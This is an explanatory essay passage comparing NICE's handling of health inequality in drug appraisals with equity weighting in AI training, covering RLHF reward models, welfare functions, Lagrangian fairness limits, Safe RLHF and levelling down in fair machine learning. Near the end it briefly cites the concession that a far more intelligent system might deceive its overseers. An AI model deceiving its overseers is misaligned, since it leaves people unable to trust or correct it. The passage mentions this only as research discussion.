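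Some respondents wanted NICE to adopt temporary weights while it commissioned research. They pointed out that NICE had used temporary scores for the latest version of its quality-of-life questionnaire. NICE replied in its *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) that every appraisal needs quality-of-life scores, whereas an inequality analysis is optional and doesn't require weights. Other respondents supported the ban and thought explicit weights too prescriptive.

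The assumption about opportunity costs may matter more than the ban. Published studies suggest that spending cuts harm deprived groups most, but the task group's experts disagreed about how far to trust those studies, and some unpublished work found no such pattern. NICE chose as its standard assumption that opportunity costs fall equally across groups. If the published studies are right, any new treatment that increases spending and benefits all areas equally will widen inequality, and the main results of a DCEA will not show it.

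NICE's drug appraisal committees can do little about inequality in how people use a treatment, because they only decide whether the NHS should offer it. They can't recommend a remedy like the vans Cookson suggested for lung checks. Committees that write NICE's broader clinical guidelines have more freedom and may use DCEA when suitable data are available.

### The first year of submissions

By July 2026, committees had published their discussions of only two DCEAs under the new rules, and NICE expected one more. NICE's board paper *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) reports that both companies used the same web-based tool to estimate how patients were spread across the five deprivation groups.

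The first was for pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy drug, as a treatment for advanced cervical cancer. The committee criticised the analysis because its data covered a broader group of cervical cancer patients, its assumptions were barely explained, and it included no test of how much the results depended on them. But separate evidence confirmed that cervical cancer is more common and causes more deaths in deprived areas. The committee accepted that the drug could reduce inequality and indicated that it could take this into account when setting the acceptable ICER.

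The other was for zanidatamab, a treatment for a type of bile duct and gallbladder cancer. Patient numbers did not differ much between richer and poorer areas, so the committee concluded that the drug would have a negligible effect on inequality. The committee also mentioned the number of eligible patients.

NICE regards two submissions in 14 months as consistent with its plan to reserve the method for exceptional cases. Cost probably also discouraged companies, which had said in the consultation that a full DCEA would be expensive and impractical for smaller firms. Since the analysis is optional, a company also has little reason to submit one that makes its drug look bad.

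Both committees relied on where patients live, which is a weak test of whether a treatment is exceptional. In England, death rates are higher in more deprived groups for 31 of 34 common physical conditions, so a drug for almost any of them could seem to reduce inequality if committees ignore the health lost elsewhere. NICE has suggested comparing diseases by how much their prevalence differs between groups, which would at least give committees a common measure.

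### Other countries

Social weights aren't standard practice elsewhere either. NICE's task group, citing a 2024 review of 46 agencies' methods manuals, says only India's recommends analysing health inequality. India's manual doesn't explain how to do the analysis or how decision-makers should combine it with cost-effectiveness.

China's health insurance agency asks companies applying for its national list of reimbursed drugs to address fairness alongside safety, effectiveness, economic value and innovation. Expert reviewers then judge fairness as a separate criterion.

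In the United States, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) evaluates drugs but has no power to decide who pays for them. It publishes QALYs and a second measure that gives every added year of life the same quality score, about 0.85. In the earlier example of the operation, the patient without a disability and the patient with a lasting one would each gain about 8.5 units from ten more years of life, instead of 10 and 7 QALYs. The second measure answers the complaint about double jeopardy without attaching a weight to disabled people. ICER also reports how much more common a disease is in disadvantaged groups than in the whole population, and leaves readers to decide how much that should matter.

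### Can anyone check the committees?

One respondent to NICE's consultation objected that a flexible threshold is just an implicit weight. NICE replied that a flexible threshold isn't equivalent to a fixed weight, because each judgement depends on the disease, the group, the causes of the inequality and the quality of the evidence. Both are right, because a committee that normally accepts £30,000 per QALY but allows £36,000 for a treatment that reduces inequality has implicitly applied a weight of 1.2 in that decision, but need not apply the same weight in the next.

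NICE could use this answer to excuse any pattern of decisions. If two committees treat similar drugs differently, each can point to some difference in the disease or the patients. The zanidatamab committee, for example, considered the number of eligible patients when it dismissed the effect on inequality. Severe beta-thalassaemia is also rare in England, yet the exa-cel committee accepted a higher ICER. The shortage of donors for ethnic minorities may well justify the difference, but there is no published rule for when it should outweigh the small number of patients.

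The exa-cel guidance doesn't disclose how much the committee raised its limit, and the ICER is confidential because it would reveal the price. An outsider therefore can't tell whether inequality changed the outcome or exa-cel would have qualified for managed access anyway.

A committee could publish the percentage by which it raised its threshold without revealing the price. Economists could then compare that increase with the one a given level of inequality aversion implies. In the study of 1,336 diseases in England, medium aversion raised the threshold by at most 18%, excluding extremes. A committee that raised its threshold by 50% would therefore have to explain why its case was so unusual.

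## What happens when AI training objectives weigh who gains and who loses?

NICE refuses to give deprived patients a fixed extra weight, but its committees do give them extra weight by accepting a higher price for a treatment because of inequality. Similarly, developers who train a chatbot on human feedback give each group of users a weight, even if they never write it down.

Some AI researchers have tried to set equity weights deliberately, often with the same welfare functions that health economists use. Many of their experiments used models that are now far out of date, so the designs and the arithmetic matter more than the models' scores.

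### Weights that nobody chose

In RLHF, developers usually pool comparisons from many people to train one reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users have low incomes but supply only 5% of the comparisons. Each low-income user then has a weight of 0.25 (5% ÷ 20%) and every other user has a weight of about 1.19 (95% ÷ 80%), so a low-income user counts about a fifth as much as anyone else.

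A comparison also shows only which answer someone prefers, not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but hurts low-income users badly.

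| | Essay advice | Grant information |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each high-income student (80% of users) | 6 | 5 |
| Benefit to each low-income student (20% of users) | 2 | 10 |
| Average benefit | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Share of comparisons won | 80% | 20% |

The grant information does more good on average but loses four comparisons out of five. It would still lose them if its benefit to low-income students were 1,000 instead of 10.

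Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the answers it could be compared with. With only two answers, this is the same as majority rule.

Adding more answers can move the minority's preferred answer into first place. Suppose the developers add four answers that every student considers worse than the grant information, but that low-income students still prefer to the essay advice. The essay advice wins 80% of its comparisons against each of the five other answers, so its count is 0.80. The grant information wins 20% against the essay advice and 100% against each of the four new answers, so its count is 0.84. It now ranks first, although no student's preferences have changed. The influence of low-income students therefore depends partly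 on which other answers the developers include.

The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of answers, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately. But more data wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always use comparisons alone to identify the answer with the highest average benefit. Developers would also have to find out how strongly people feel, but a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

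Chakraborty and colleagues measured how poorly a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, trained the reward model on both groups' pooled comparisons, and checked how often it predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority in the data | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
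|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the harm to the minority occurs as the ratio of majority to minority data rises from 1:1 to 2:1. A minority that supplies a third of the data gets less than a third of the influence, because when the two groups disagree about a pair of answers, the answer the larger group prefers gets the higher score, however small its majority. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers.

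Systems that make predictions about people also contain hidden weights. In *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, Hu and Chen (2018) calculated the welfare weights that would justify a trained loan classifier's decisions. Suppose a poor applicant and a rich one get the same score, but the loan would do the poor applicant four times as much good. A lender who treats them as equally deserving has implicitly given the rich applicant's welfare four times the weight. Inferring weights from decisions in this way is the same exercise as calculating the lowest equity weight that would justify a committee's decision, and a developer could publish the result in the same way.

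### Three outcomes for two groups

A developer can choose a fixed weight for each group, multiply each group's average reward by its weight and add up the results. This is the simplest form of scalarisation, which means combining several objectives into one number.

The main alternatives are concave welfare functions, which favour balanced outcomes over unbalanced ones with the same total. One is the Atkinson function from health economics. Nash welfare multiplies the groups' outcomes together and ranks options in the same order as an Atkinson function with ε = 1. The generalised Gini function uses rank-dependent weights, giving the most weight to the worst-off group and less to each group above it. Maximin counts only the worst-off group.

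Suppose a developer can release one of three versions of a chatbot. The first gives group A a benefit of 10 and group B a benefit of 2, the second does the reverse, and the third gives each group 5.

| Rule | (10, 2) | (2, 10) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | **6.0** | **6.0** | 5.0 |
| 60% on group A, 40% on group B | **6.8** | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | **5.0** |
| Generalised Gini, two-thirds on the worse-off | 4.7 | 4.7 | **5.0** |
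| Maximin | 2.0 | 2.0 | **5.0** |

The balanced version, (5, 5), never scores highest under fixed weights. If group A's weight is w and group B's is 1 − w, the first version scores 2 + 8w and the second scores 10 − 8w. These two scores add up to 12, so at least one is 6 or more, while the balanced version always scores 5.

Suppose the developer starts with (10, 2) and tries to help group B by giving it five times group A's weight. The balanced version now scores higher than the original, but (2, 10) scores higher than both and leaves group A with only 2. An Atkinson function avoids this overshoot because group B's weight falls as its benefit rises.

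The balanced version lowers the average benefit from 6 to 5. An Atkinson function selects it at any ε above about 0.65. That threshold is low compared with the values found in health surveys, but the gap here is large, since the other version gives one group five times as much as the other. If the balanced version gave each group 7, equal weights would select it too.

A developer could also toss a coin to choose between the first two versions. Both groups would then have a fair chance and could expect 6 on average, more than the balanced version offers. But the result would be unfair however the coin landed, because one group would get 10 and the other 2.

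Whether a welfare function favours the coin toss depends on the order of the calculation. If the developer averages the possible outcomes before applying an Atkinson function with ε = 1, the coin toss scores 6 and ranks above the balanced version. If she scores each possible outcome and then averages the scores, the coin toss gets 4.5 and ranks below it.

Researchers disagree about whether to apply the welfare function before or after averaging outcomes. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply it first and average the resulting scores. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects that approach as unable to guarantee fairness, and applies the function to average outcomes instead. That criticism seems too general. If a coin toss decides whether each answer from a chatbot is worth 10 or 2 to a user,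 someone who asks thousands of questions will get close to 6 per question, so averaging outcomes first makes sense for her. It makes less sense for a family applying for one mortgage, which will get either 10 or 2 and never the average.

### Why fairer objectives are harder to train on

Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards from each step. Fixed weights fit this procedure because a unit of reward for group B is worth the same at every step. Under a concave function, that unit's value depends on how much each group gets over the whole run, so a developer can't calculate the final score by adding up a separate score for each step.

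Fan and colleagues proved that even approximately maximizing expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, including in problems small enough to write out as a table. Their learning method still achieved higher Nash welfare than fixed weights or mixtures of fixed weights, so useful solutions are possible even though near-perfect ones can't be guaranteed.

A plan that is fair from the start may also stop looking fair halfway through. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) gives an example in which the best plan from the first step calls for one action at the second step, but a fresh calculation at the second step favours another. The fresh calculation includes only future rewards, not what each user has already received. Health economists similarly disagree about whether to give priority to people who are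 ill now or to people who have had less health over their lives.

Many AI systems learn by reducing errors. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, showed that treating a low error rate as a benefit can change which system counts as fairest. Suppose one system makes errors for 2% of group A and 19% of group B, and another makes errors for 12% of each. The first system's accuracy is 98% for group A and 81% for group B, a fairly small proportional gap, and Nash welfare ranks that system higher. But its error rate is almost ten times as high for group B as for group A, and a measure that squares the error rates before averaging them ranks the second system higher. Choosing between accuracy and errors resembles choosing between years of life and years in good health, a choice that changed the equity weights in England several times over.

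Small groups also cause a statistical problem. Nash welfare multiplies outcomes, so if one group's outcome is close to zero, a small mistake in estimating it can change the whole score. Cousins found that measures based on errors are easier to estimate reliably. But a system can still appear fair to a small group in its training data and be unfair to that group in use.

### Predictions about people

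A developer can apply a welfare function during training or afterwards. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) describes both options for a bank. The bank could train a system to predict who will repay a loan, then choose the set of loans with the highest welfare. Or it could train the system on a mixture of prediction error and welfare, but then it must also decide how much accuracy to give up for a unit of welfare. The paper suggests QALYs as the measure of benefit for health applications, but most AI systems have no such ready-made unit.

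In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) trained systems to make as few errors as possible while reaching a minimum score on a welfare function. The function measures how good a system would look to someone who disliked risk and didn't know which of the affected people she would be. It ranks systems with the same average benefit in the same order as Atkinson's measure of inequality.

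Unlike pure equality measures, their measure does not rank a system higher just because it benefits everyone equally. Suppose one system gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A pure equality measure ranks the first higher, even though four of the five people are better off under the second and the fifth loses only 0.02. Maximin also ranks the first higher, because 0.8 is more than 0.78. An Atkinson function would do so only if ε were above about 65.

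Heidari and colleagues tested the method on data about criminal defendants and neighbourhood crime. For the defendants, they counted a correct prediction as a benefit of 1, an error in the person's favour as 1.5 and an error against them as 0. As the researchers raised the minimum level of welfare, benefits became more equal and error rates differed less between racial groups. Accuracy fell too, and it fell further when they assumed a stronger dislike of risk.

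Less encouragingly, the system reached the higher minimum largely by making its predictions more favourable overall. Under this measure, the ideal system would give every defendant the favourable prediction, because nobody else's losses count. Health economists would object that this ignores opportunity cost. If a court releases a dangerous defendant who later commits a crime, the calculation leaves out the harm to the victims.

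### Otters, traffic and taxes

In reinforcement learning, Siddique and colleagues compared ordinary training, which maximises the average, with training on a generalised Gini function. They used three simulations, in which the system managed populations of sea otters and the shellfish they eat (abalone), controlled traffic lights for four roads, or divided bandwidth among 16 computers.

Ordinary training produced a higher combined density of otters and abalone, but a larger gap between the two species. The Gini versions lowered the combined density and raised the density of whichever species was scarcer. In the traffic simulation, they increased the average waiting time but spread the waiting more evenly between roads, and Siddique and colleagues considered the loss in average performance limited.

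The worst-off user gets a weight of 1, and each user above gets half the weight of the one below. The ratio between the highest and lowest weights therefore grows with the number of users. Across the three simulations, it is 2 to 1 for the species, 8 to 1 for the roads, and 32,768 to 1 for the 16 computers. Because the weights depend only on rank, the ratio is the same even when all 16 computers have almost the same bandwidth.

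In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) had an AI planner set income taxes in a simulated economy. Other AI agents gathered materials, traded them and built houses, each trying to maximise its own utility after tax. The planner set the rates once a year for ten simulated years, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the agents.

The researchers tried two rewards for the planner. One was equality multiplied by productivity. That reward still increases when productivity falls by 10%, provided equality rises by more than about 11%. The other was the agents' average utility, with each agent weighted by the inverse of its income before tax, so an agent that earned a tenth as much as another counted ten times as much. Poorer agents already gained more utility from an extra coin, and the weight multiplied that gain.

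In a very simple economy, the planner set nearly the same taxes as economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula, which suggests the method works. In a more complicated economy with four agents, it scored 12% higher than the formula on equality times productivity and 8% higher on weighted utility, even though the agents learned ways to reduce their taxes. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% improvement in the trade-off between equality and productivity.

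These percentages measure success by the planner's reward, so they don't show how much total output the agents gave up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also cautions that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on the choice of welfare function. Zheng and colleagues treat that choice as the designer's to make and warn against applying their results to real economies.

### When the welfare function made no difference

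The closest counterpart to an inequality aversion survey is an experiment in which people judged the results of different welfare functions. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them into small groups. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model then drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on.

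A reward model used each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each statement. A welfare function combined these predictions into a group score for each statement, and the researchers showed people the statement with the highest score. The function was the Atkinson formula under another name. When its parameter was 0, it selected the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. As the parameter approached infinity, it selected the statement with the highest predicted agreement from whoever agreed least.

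The method worked well with the parameter at 0. People preferred the chosen statements to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. When a question had divided a group at the start, a statement won everyone's support 41% of the time.

Changing the welfare function had no reliable effect. Bakker and colleagues compared statements chosen by average agreement, by Nash welfare and by maximin, and none of them scored higher than the others on the measure it was supposed to maximise. The only clear difference was that the most reluctant member agreed more with statements chosen for average agreement than with those chosen by maximin, which is meant to maximise that member's agreement.

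Bakker and colleagues suggest that the statements with the highest average agreement already served dissenters well. The design probably contributed too. The same model generated all 16 drafts from the opinions it was meant to reconcile, so few drafts are likely to have pleased most of a group at the expense of one member. In the Malawian study, too, equity weights changed little because few of the choices were close.

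In this experiment, leaving out someone's opinion had a larger effect than changing how the formula weighted it. The researchers sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling anyone. On a seven-point scale, those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did.

### Training for the worst-off group

Maximin is the most extreme of these rules, and machine-learning researchers use it often. When the outcomes are errors, they call it group-robust training. The procedure repeatedly finds the group with the most errors and adjusts the system to help that group, rather than to reduce the average error.

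Chakraborty and colleagues applied the same idea to RLHF in a method they call MaxMin-RLHF. It groups users by the answers they prefer, using no other information about them, and trains a reward model for each group. At every step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the chatbot on that group's reward.

The first test of MaxMin-RLHF trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Four-fifths of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced reviews that were positive but too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

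A larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters and three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's. Each cell shows the majority group's figure first, then the minority group's.

| Pair of groups | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% and 52% | 55% and 45% | 58% and 60% |
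| Second | 54% and 54% | 54% and 46% | 55% and 56% |
| Third | 56% and 53% | 56% and 45% | 58% and 56% |

With one reward model and a 10:1 majority, training made the chatbot worse for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF reversed this in all three pairs. The test used only 50 prompts, so chance could shift any result by about seven points, but the consistent pattern makes the benefit to minorities fairly believable.

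The majority seems to have lost nothing, which is surprising for a rule that ignores everyone except the worst-off. This is probably because the groups' wishes were compatible, since a film review can easily be both positive and short. The experiment therefore shows that one reward model can neglect a minority unnecessarily, but it provides little evidence of how much maximin harms other groups when one group can gain only if another loses.

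MaxMin-RLHF also equalises only the groups' average rewards over many answers, not their rewards from each answer. In the earlier example, if the chatbot could switch at random between (10, 2) and (2, 10), each group would average 6. The method would choose this over (5, 5) because the minimum is higher, even though every single answer would still suit one group much better than the other. *MPO* (2025) shows that maximin generalises the weighted-sum method, with the weights always set to make the total as low as possible.

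### Where the parameters came from

The rules in these experiments imply very different degrees of aversion to inequality. We can compare them with the health surveys by applying them to the gap in the English questionnaire, between a worst-off group with an outcome of 62 and a best-off group with 74.

| Rule | Weight on a small gain to the worst-off (best-off = 1) |
|---|---|
| Heidari and colleagues, when comparing five prediction systems | 1.04 |
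| Nash welfare | 1.2 |
| Recent health surveys | Just above 1 to about 7 |
| Siddique and colleagues, two species | 2 |
| Siddique and colleagues, four roads | 8 |
| Siddique and colleagues, 16 computers | 32,768 |
| Maximin | Infinite |

Health economists argue about whether the right weight is nearer 2 or 7. The AI experiments range from almost no priority for the worst-off to absolute priority, and none of the values comes from a survey of what people consider fair. Heidari and colleagues note that the minimum level of welfare must be chosen carefully, but leave the choice to the user. Bakker and colleagues used average agreement for their main results because it was easier to interpret. Chakraborty and colleagues took maximin from a principle in the work of the economist Amartya Sen. That is at least an ethical reason for the choice, but it doesn't show that users would accept it.

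Recent work hasn't changed this much. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the generalised Gini function and recommends it for its simplicity and mathematical properties. Those are good reasons to choose a type of function, but they don't determine how steep its weights should be. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* observes that most research on aligning chatbots with human preferences still relies on a single reward, although some researchers now use several.

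Developers could use threshold analysis from health economics when they choose between finished systems. In the example of the three chatbots, they would report that the balanced version scores highest at any ε above 0.65, so people who disagreed about whether ε should be 1 or 10 could still agree on the choice. Recalculating the scores of existing systems takes almost no work. But if the welfare function is part of the training, each value of ε may produce a different system, and the developer has to train several of them to find the value at which the choice changes.

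## How can fairness be kept as a separate criterion in AI training and evaluation?

A developer who doesn't want to choose ε can instead train the system to maximise the main reward while requiring every group's average reward to reach a floor, or while capping the gap between groups. She can also leave fairness out of training and check finished systems group by group. Checking afterwards seems to keep fairness outside the main number, as a NICE committee does, but a limit applied during training becomes a weight on the groups' rewards.

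### How a limit becomes a weight

Suppose a chatbot serves equal numbers of urban and rural users, and rural users are harder to serve. The best average rewards the developer can achieve for the two groups, U and R, satisfy U² + 4R² = 10,000. Urban users could get 100 if rural users got nothing, while rural users could never get more than 50. Maximising the overall average gives urban users about 89 and rural users about 22. The developer thinks 22 is too little and sets a floor of 30 for rural users. The highest overall average that meets the floor gives urban users 80 and rural users 30.

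A common way to train under such a limit is the Lagrangian method, which adds the limit to the objective with a multiplier, λ (lambda):

overall average + λ × (R − 30)

While R is below 30, the procedure raises λ, so improvements for rural users count for more. When R is above 30, it lowers λ, though never below zero. In this example λ settles at 0.25. Rural users already make up half of the overall average, so their total weight is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for urban users. The developer would have got the same chatbot by giving rural users an equity weight of 1.5 and setting no floor.

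| Floor for rural users | Urban reward | Rural reward | Overall average | λ | Implied weight on rural users (urban = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89.4 | 22.4 | 55.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 80 | 30 | 55 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0.83 | 2.7 |

The floor of 20 has no effect because rural users already get more than that.

Economists call λ the shadow price of the limit. At a floor of 30, raising the floor by one point lowers the overall average by about 0.25. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, derived this shadow price for fairness limits on classifiers, which are systems that sort people into categories, and cautioned that it holds only for small changes. Here, a shadow price of 0.25 suggests that ten more points for rural users would lower average reward by 2.5 points, but in the table it falls by 5. In their earlier paper, Hu and Chen interpreted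 fairness limits as shifting welfare weight between individuals and groups.

A floor therefore doesn't remove the trade-off. The developer chooses the minimum reward, and the optimiser finds the weight needed to reach it, whereas an equity weight is fixed in advance and the rewards depend on it. This difference matters when her assumptions about the users are wrong. Suppose rural users turn out to be even harder to serve, so the best combinations of urban reward U and rural reward R satisfy U² + 8R² = 10,000. With a rural floor of 30, the urban reward falls to 53 and the implied weight on rural users rises to 4.5. With a fixed weight of 1.5, urban users would get 88 and rural users only 17.

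A developer can read λ, the implied weight on fairness, at the end of training and publish it alongside the fairness floor. Outsiders could then check the weight, which they can't do with NICE's flexible threshold.

A limit can sometimes produce a result that no weight can. In the earlier example, three versions of a chatbot give two groups 10 and 2, 2 and 10, or 5 and 5. No fixed weights select the balanced version, but a floor of 4 for each group does, because the other two versions fall below it. This works if the developer checks finished versions against the floor. Lagrangian training only adjusts weights, so it can't settle on the balanced version. It may instead mix the other two, which meets the floor on average but not in any single answer.

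### Separate models for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the Lagrangian method to limit harm from a chatbot while making it as helpful as possible. This limit protects everyone rather than a particular group, but a developer could build a fairness limit the same way.

If someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful than a refusal but more harmful. In ordinary RLHF, the people who compare answers must say which is better overall, so each privately decides how much harm should count. Dai and colleagues asked raters to check every answer against 14 categories of harm, then rank the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Pairs of raters agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

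The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the judgements about harm. The cost model also learned from labels that marked each answer as harmful or harmless. Because of these labels, harmful answers have a cost above zero and harmless ones a cost below it, so the developers know where to set the limit.

Ideally, every answer would cost less than zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the resulting objective in a compact form, which training maximises on average:

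reward − λ × (cost − limit)

After three rounds of training, Alpaca-7B's share of harmful answers to a set of test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges found the final version more helpful than the original. Alpaca-7B is a small model that today's chatbots have long surpassed.

Dai and colleagues compared this method with training on seven fixed weights for cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one aim to the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as letting λ change. This is good evidence that developers struggle to guess the right weight in advance, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight could match a changing λ, because the researchers tried nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5.

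A limit on average cost can also hide who is harmed. Suppose 90% of requests are in English, with an average cost of −1, and 10% are in Swahili, with an average cost of +5. The overall average is −0.4, so the chatbot passes, even though its Swahili answers are harmful on average. The cost model is separate from the reward model, but training averages its scores across people in the same way. To protect Swahili speakers, the developer would need a separate limit for them, with its own λ.

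Later methods make the limit stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) says the 2025 paper's method aims to meet the limit with high probability. It also describes RAD, which applies a dominance test, like those in DCEA, to the distribution of costs. But a test on everyone's pooled costs still wouldn't show which language the harmful answers were in.

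### Is one number enough?

Safe RLHF uses separate labels and models for helpfulness and harm, but at each step its training still maximises one number, helpfulness minus λ times harm. AI researchers disagree about whether a single number can adequately represent goals.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. For example, a system rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to learn how tides move them, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. The reward is a single number at each step. Silver and colleagues say this number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and they treat learning with several separate objectives as a special case.

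Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They also point out that a weighted sum can't reach every good compromise, such as the balanced chatbot above. Some priorities can't be expressed as a single number when the scores vary continuously, such as a rule to protect the worst-off group first and use the overall average only to break ties. With a short list of options, though, putting a very large weight on the worst-off group's score has the same effect as this rule.

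Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) studied the limits of reward mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action. They proved that no such reward can express certain tasks, though an efficient algorithm can tell whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if so. (Doina Precup was also an author of *Reward is enough*.)

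A reward that scores each decision separately can't express some simple fairness rules. Suppose a bank's AI system decides whether to interview loan applicants in two towns, and the bank only wants both towns to be treated the same. The reward consists of four scores, one for interviewing and one for not interviewing in each town. The two equal policies, interviewing in both towns or in neither, together use each score once. So do the two unequal policies, which interview in only one of the towns. Both pairs therefore have the same total, and the equal policies can't both score higher than the unequal ones.

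These results are stronger evidence against adding up separate scores than against using a single number. An Atkinson function also produces a single number, and it selects the balanced chatbot, though it is harder to train on.

For many designers' purposes, the practical case for separate rewards seems stronger than the mathematical one. Vamplew and colleagues argue that engineers are usually not experts in ethics or law and can't be expected to specify the right trade-off on the first attempt. When a system with one reward does something bad, the only explanation available is that the action had the highest expected reward. If the rewards are separate, investigators can see which objective was outweighed and what the system would have done under a different trade-off. Williams similarly asked public bodies to state how much weight they gave each principle.

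Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle of review and adjustment. The system first learns a set of good policies for different trade-offs, then someone selects one, and an overseer reviews the results. If the trade-off proves wrong, the overseer can switch to another policy without retraining, so a developer would not have to train a new system for every value of ε. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a similar method for chatbots, which leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates an answer.

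Separate rewards don't guarantee that people can control an AI system. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a system far more intelligent than people might deceive its overseers or behave in ways too complex for them to understand.

### When a smaller gap helps nobody

The bank could easily express its rule as a limit on the gap between the two towns, but treating both towns equally badly would also meet that limit.

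Hu and Chen showed in 2019 that a stricter fairness limit can leave both groups worse off. They studied linear classifiers, which separate people with a straight boundary, and measured each group's welfare by the share of its members who got a favourable prediction. As they tightened the limit in small steps, the classifier's own objective never improved. Over some ranges nobody's prediction changed, and at other points both groups got fewer favourable predictions. In a standard dataset, with men and women as the groups, they found examples of stricter limits that left both groups worse off.

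Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. A new version approves 50% and 38%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, but both groups get fewer loans. Anyone who gives both groups a positive weight and regards a loan as a benefit would prefer the first version.

Part of the problem in Hu and Chen's experiment was that the limit applied to the statistical association between group membership and distance from the decision boundary, which is easier to optimise than approval rates themselves. Hu and Chen argue that the result doesn't depend on this stand-in, but it does depend on their measure of welfare, which counts every favourable prediction as a gain, even one that leads to a loan the borrower can't repay.

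A system can become more equal by making a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They illustrate it with a hypothetical AI system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than white patients.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system for predicting cancer flags 80% of white patients who will develop it and 60% of Black patients who will. The developers lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, which raises their figure to 70% but causes more false alarms. Raising it further would cause too many. The developers could accept the remaining 10-point gap, or they could close it by flagging fewer white patients, until the system finds only 70% of their cancers too. The system would then miss 100 more cases for every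 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, without finding any more among Black patients.

Developers may lower one group's detection rate without meaning to. A rule that two groups must have equal detection rates doesn't set how high the rates should be, so developers usually choose the most accurate system that satisfies it. They lose the least accuracy by changing the least certain predictions, which raises the rate in one group and lowers it in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that this is the best strategy for a classifier whose confidence scores are accurate. Levelling up, which raises the lower rate without reducing the other, would mean changing more certain predictions and would reduce accuracy more.

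Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two popular fairness toolkits on the toolkits' own introductory examples. With Fairlearn, results improved for the worse-served group and got worse for the better-served group under all three fairness measures they tried. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 showed the same pattern, and some of that toolkit's other examples failed to improve fairness even on the training data. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't prove the losses were avoidable, and they blame the way researchers report fairness for making it hard to tell.

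Mittelstadt and colleagues report that Zietlow and colleagues examined fairness methods for computer vision and found that most of them reduced detection rates, on average, for every group.

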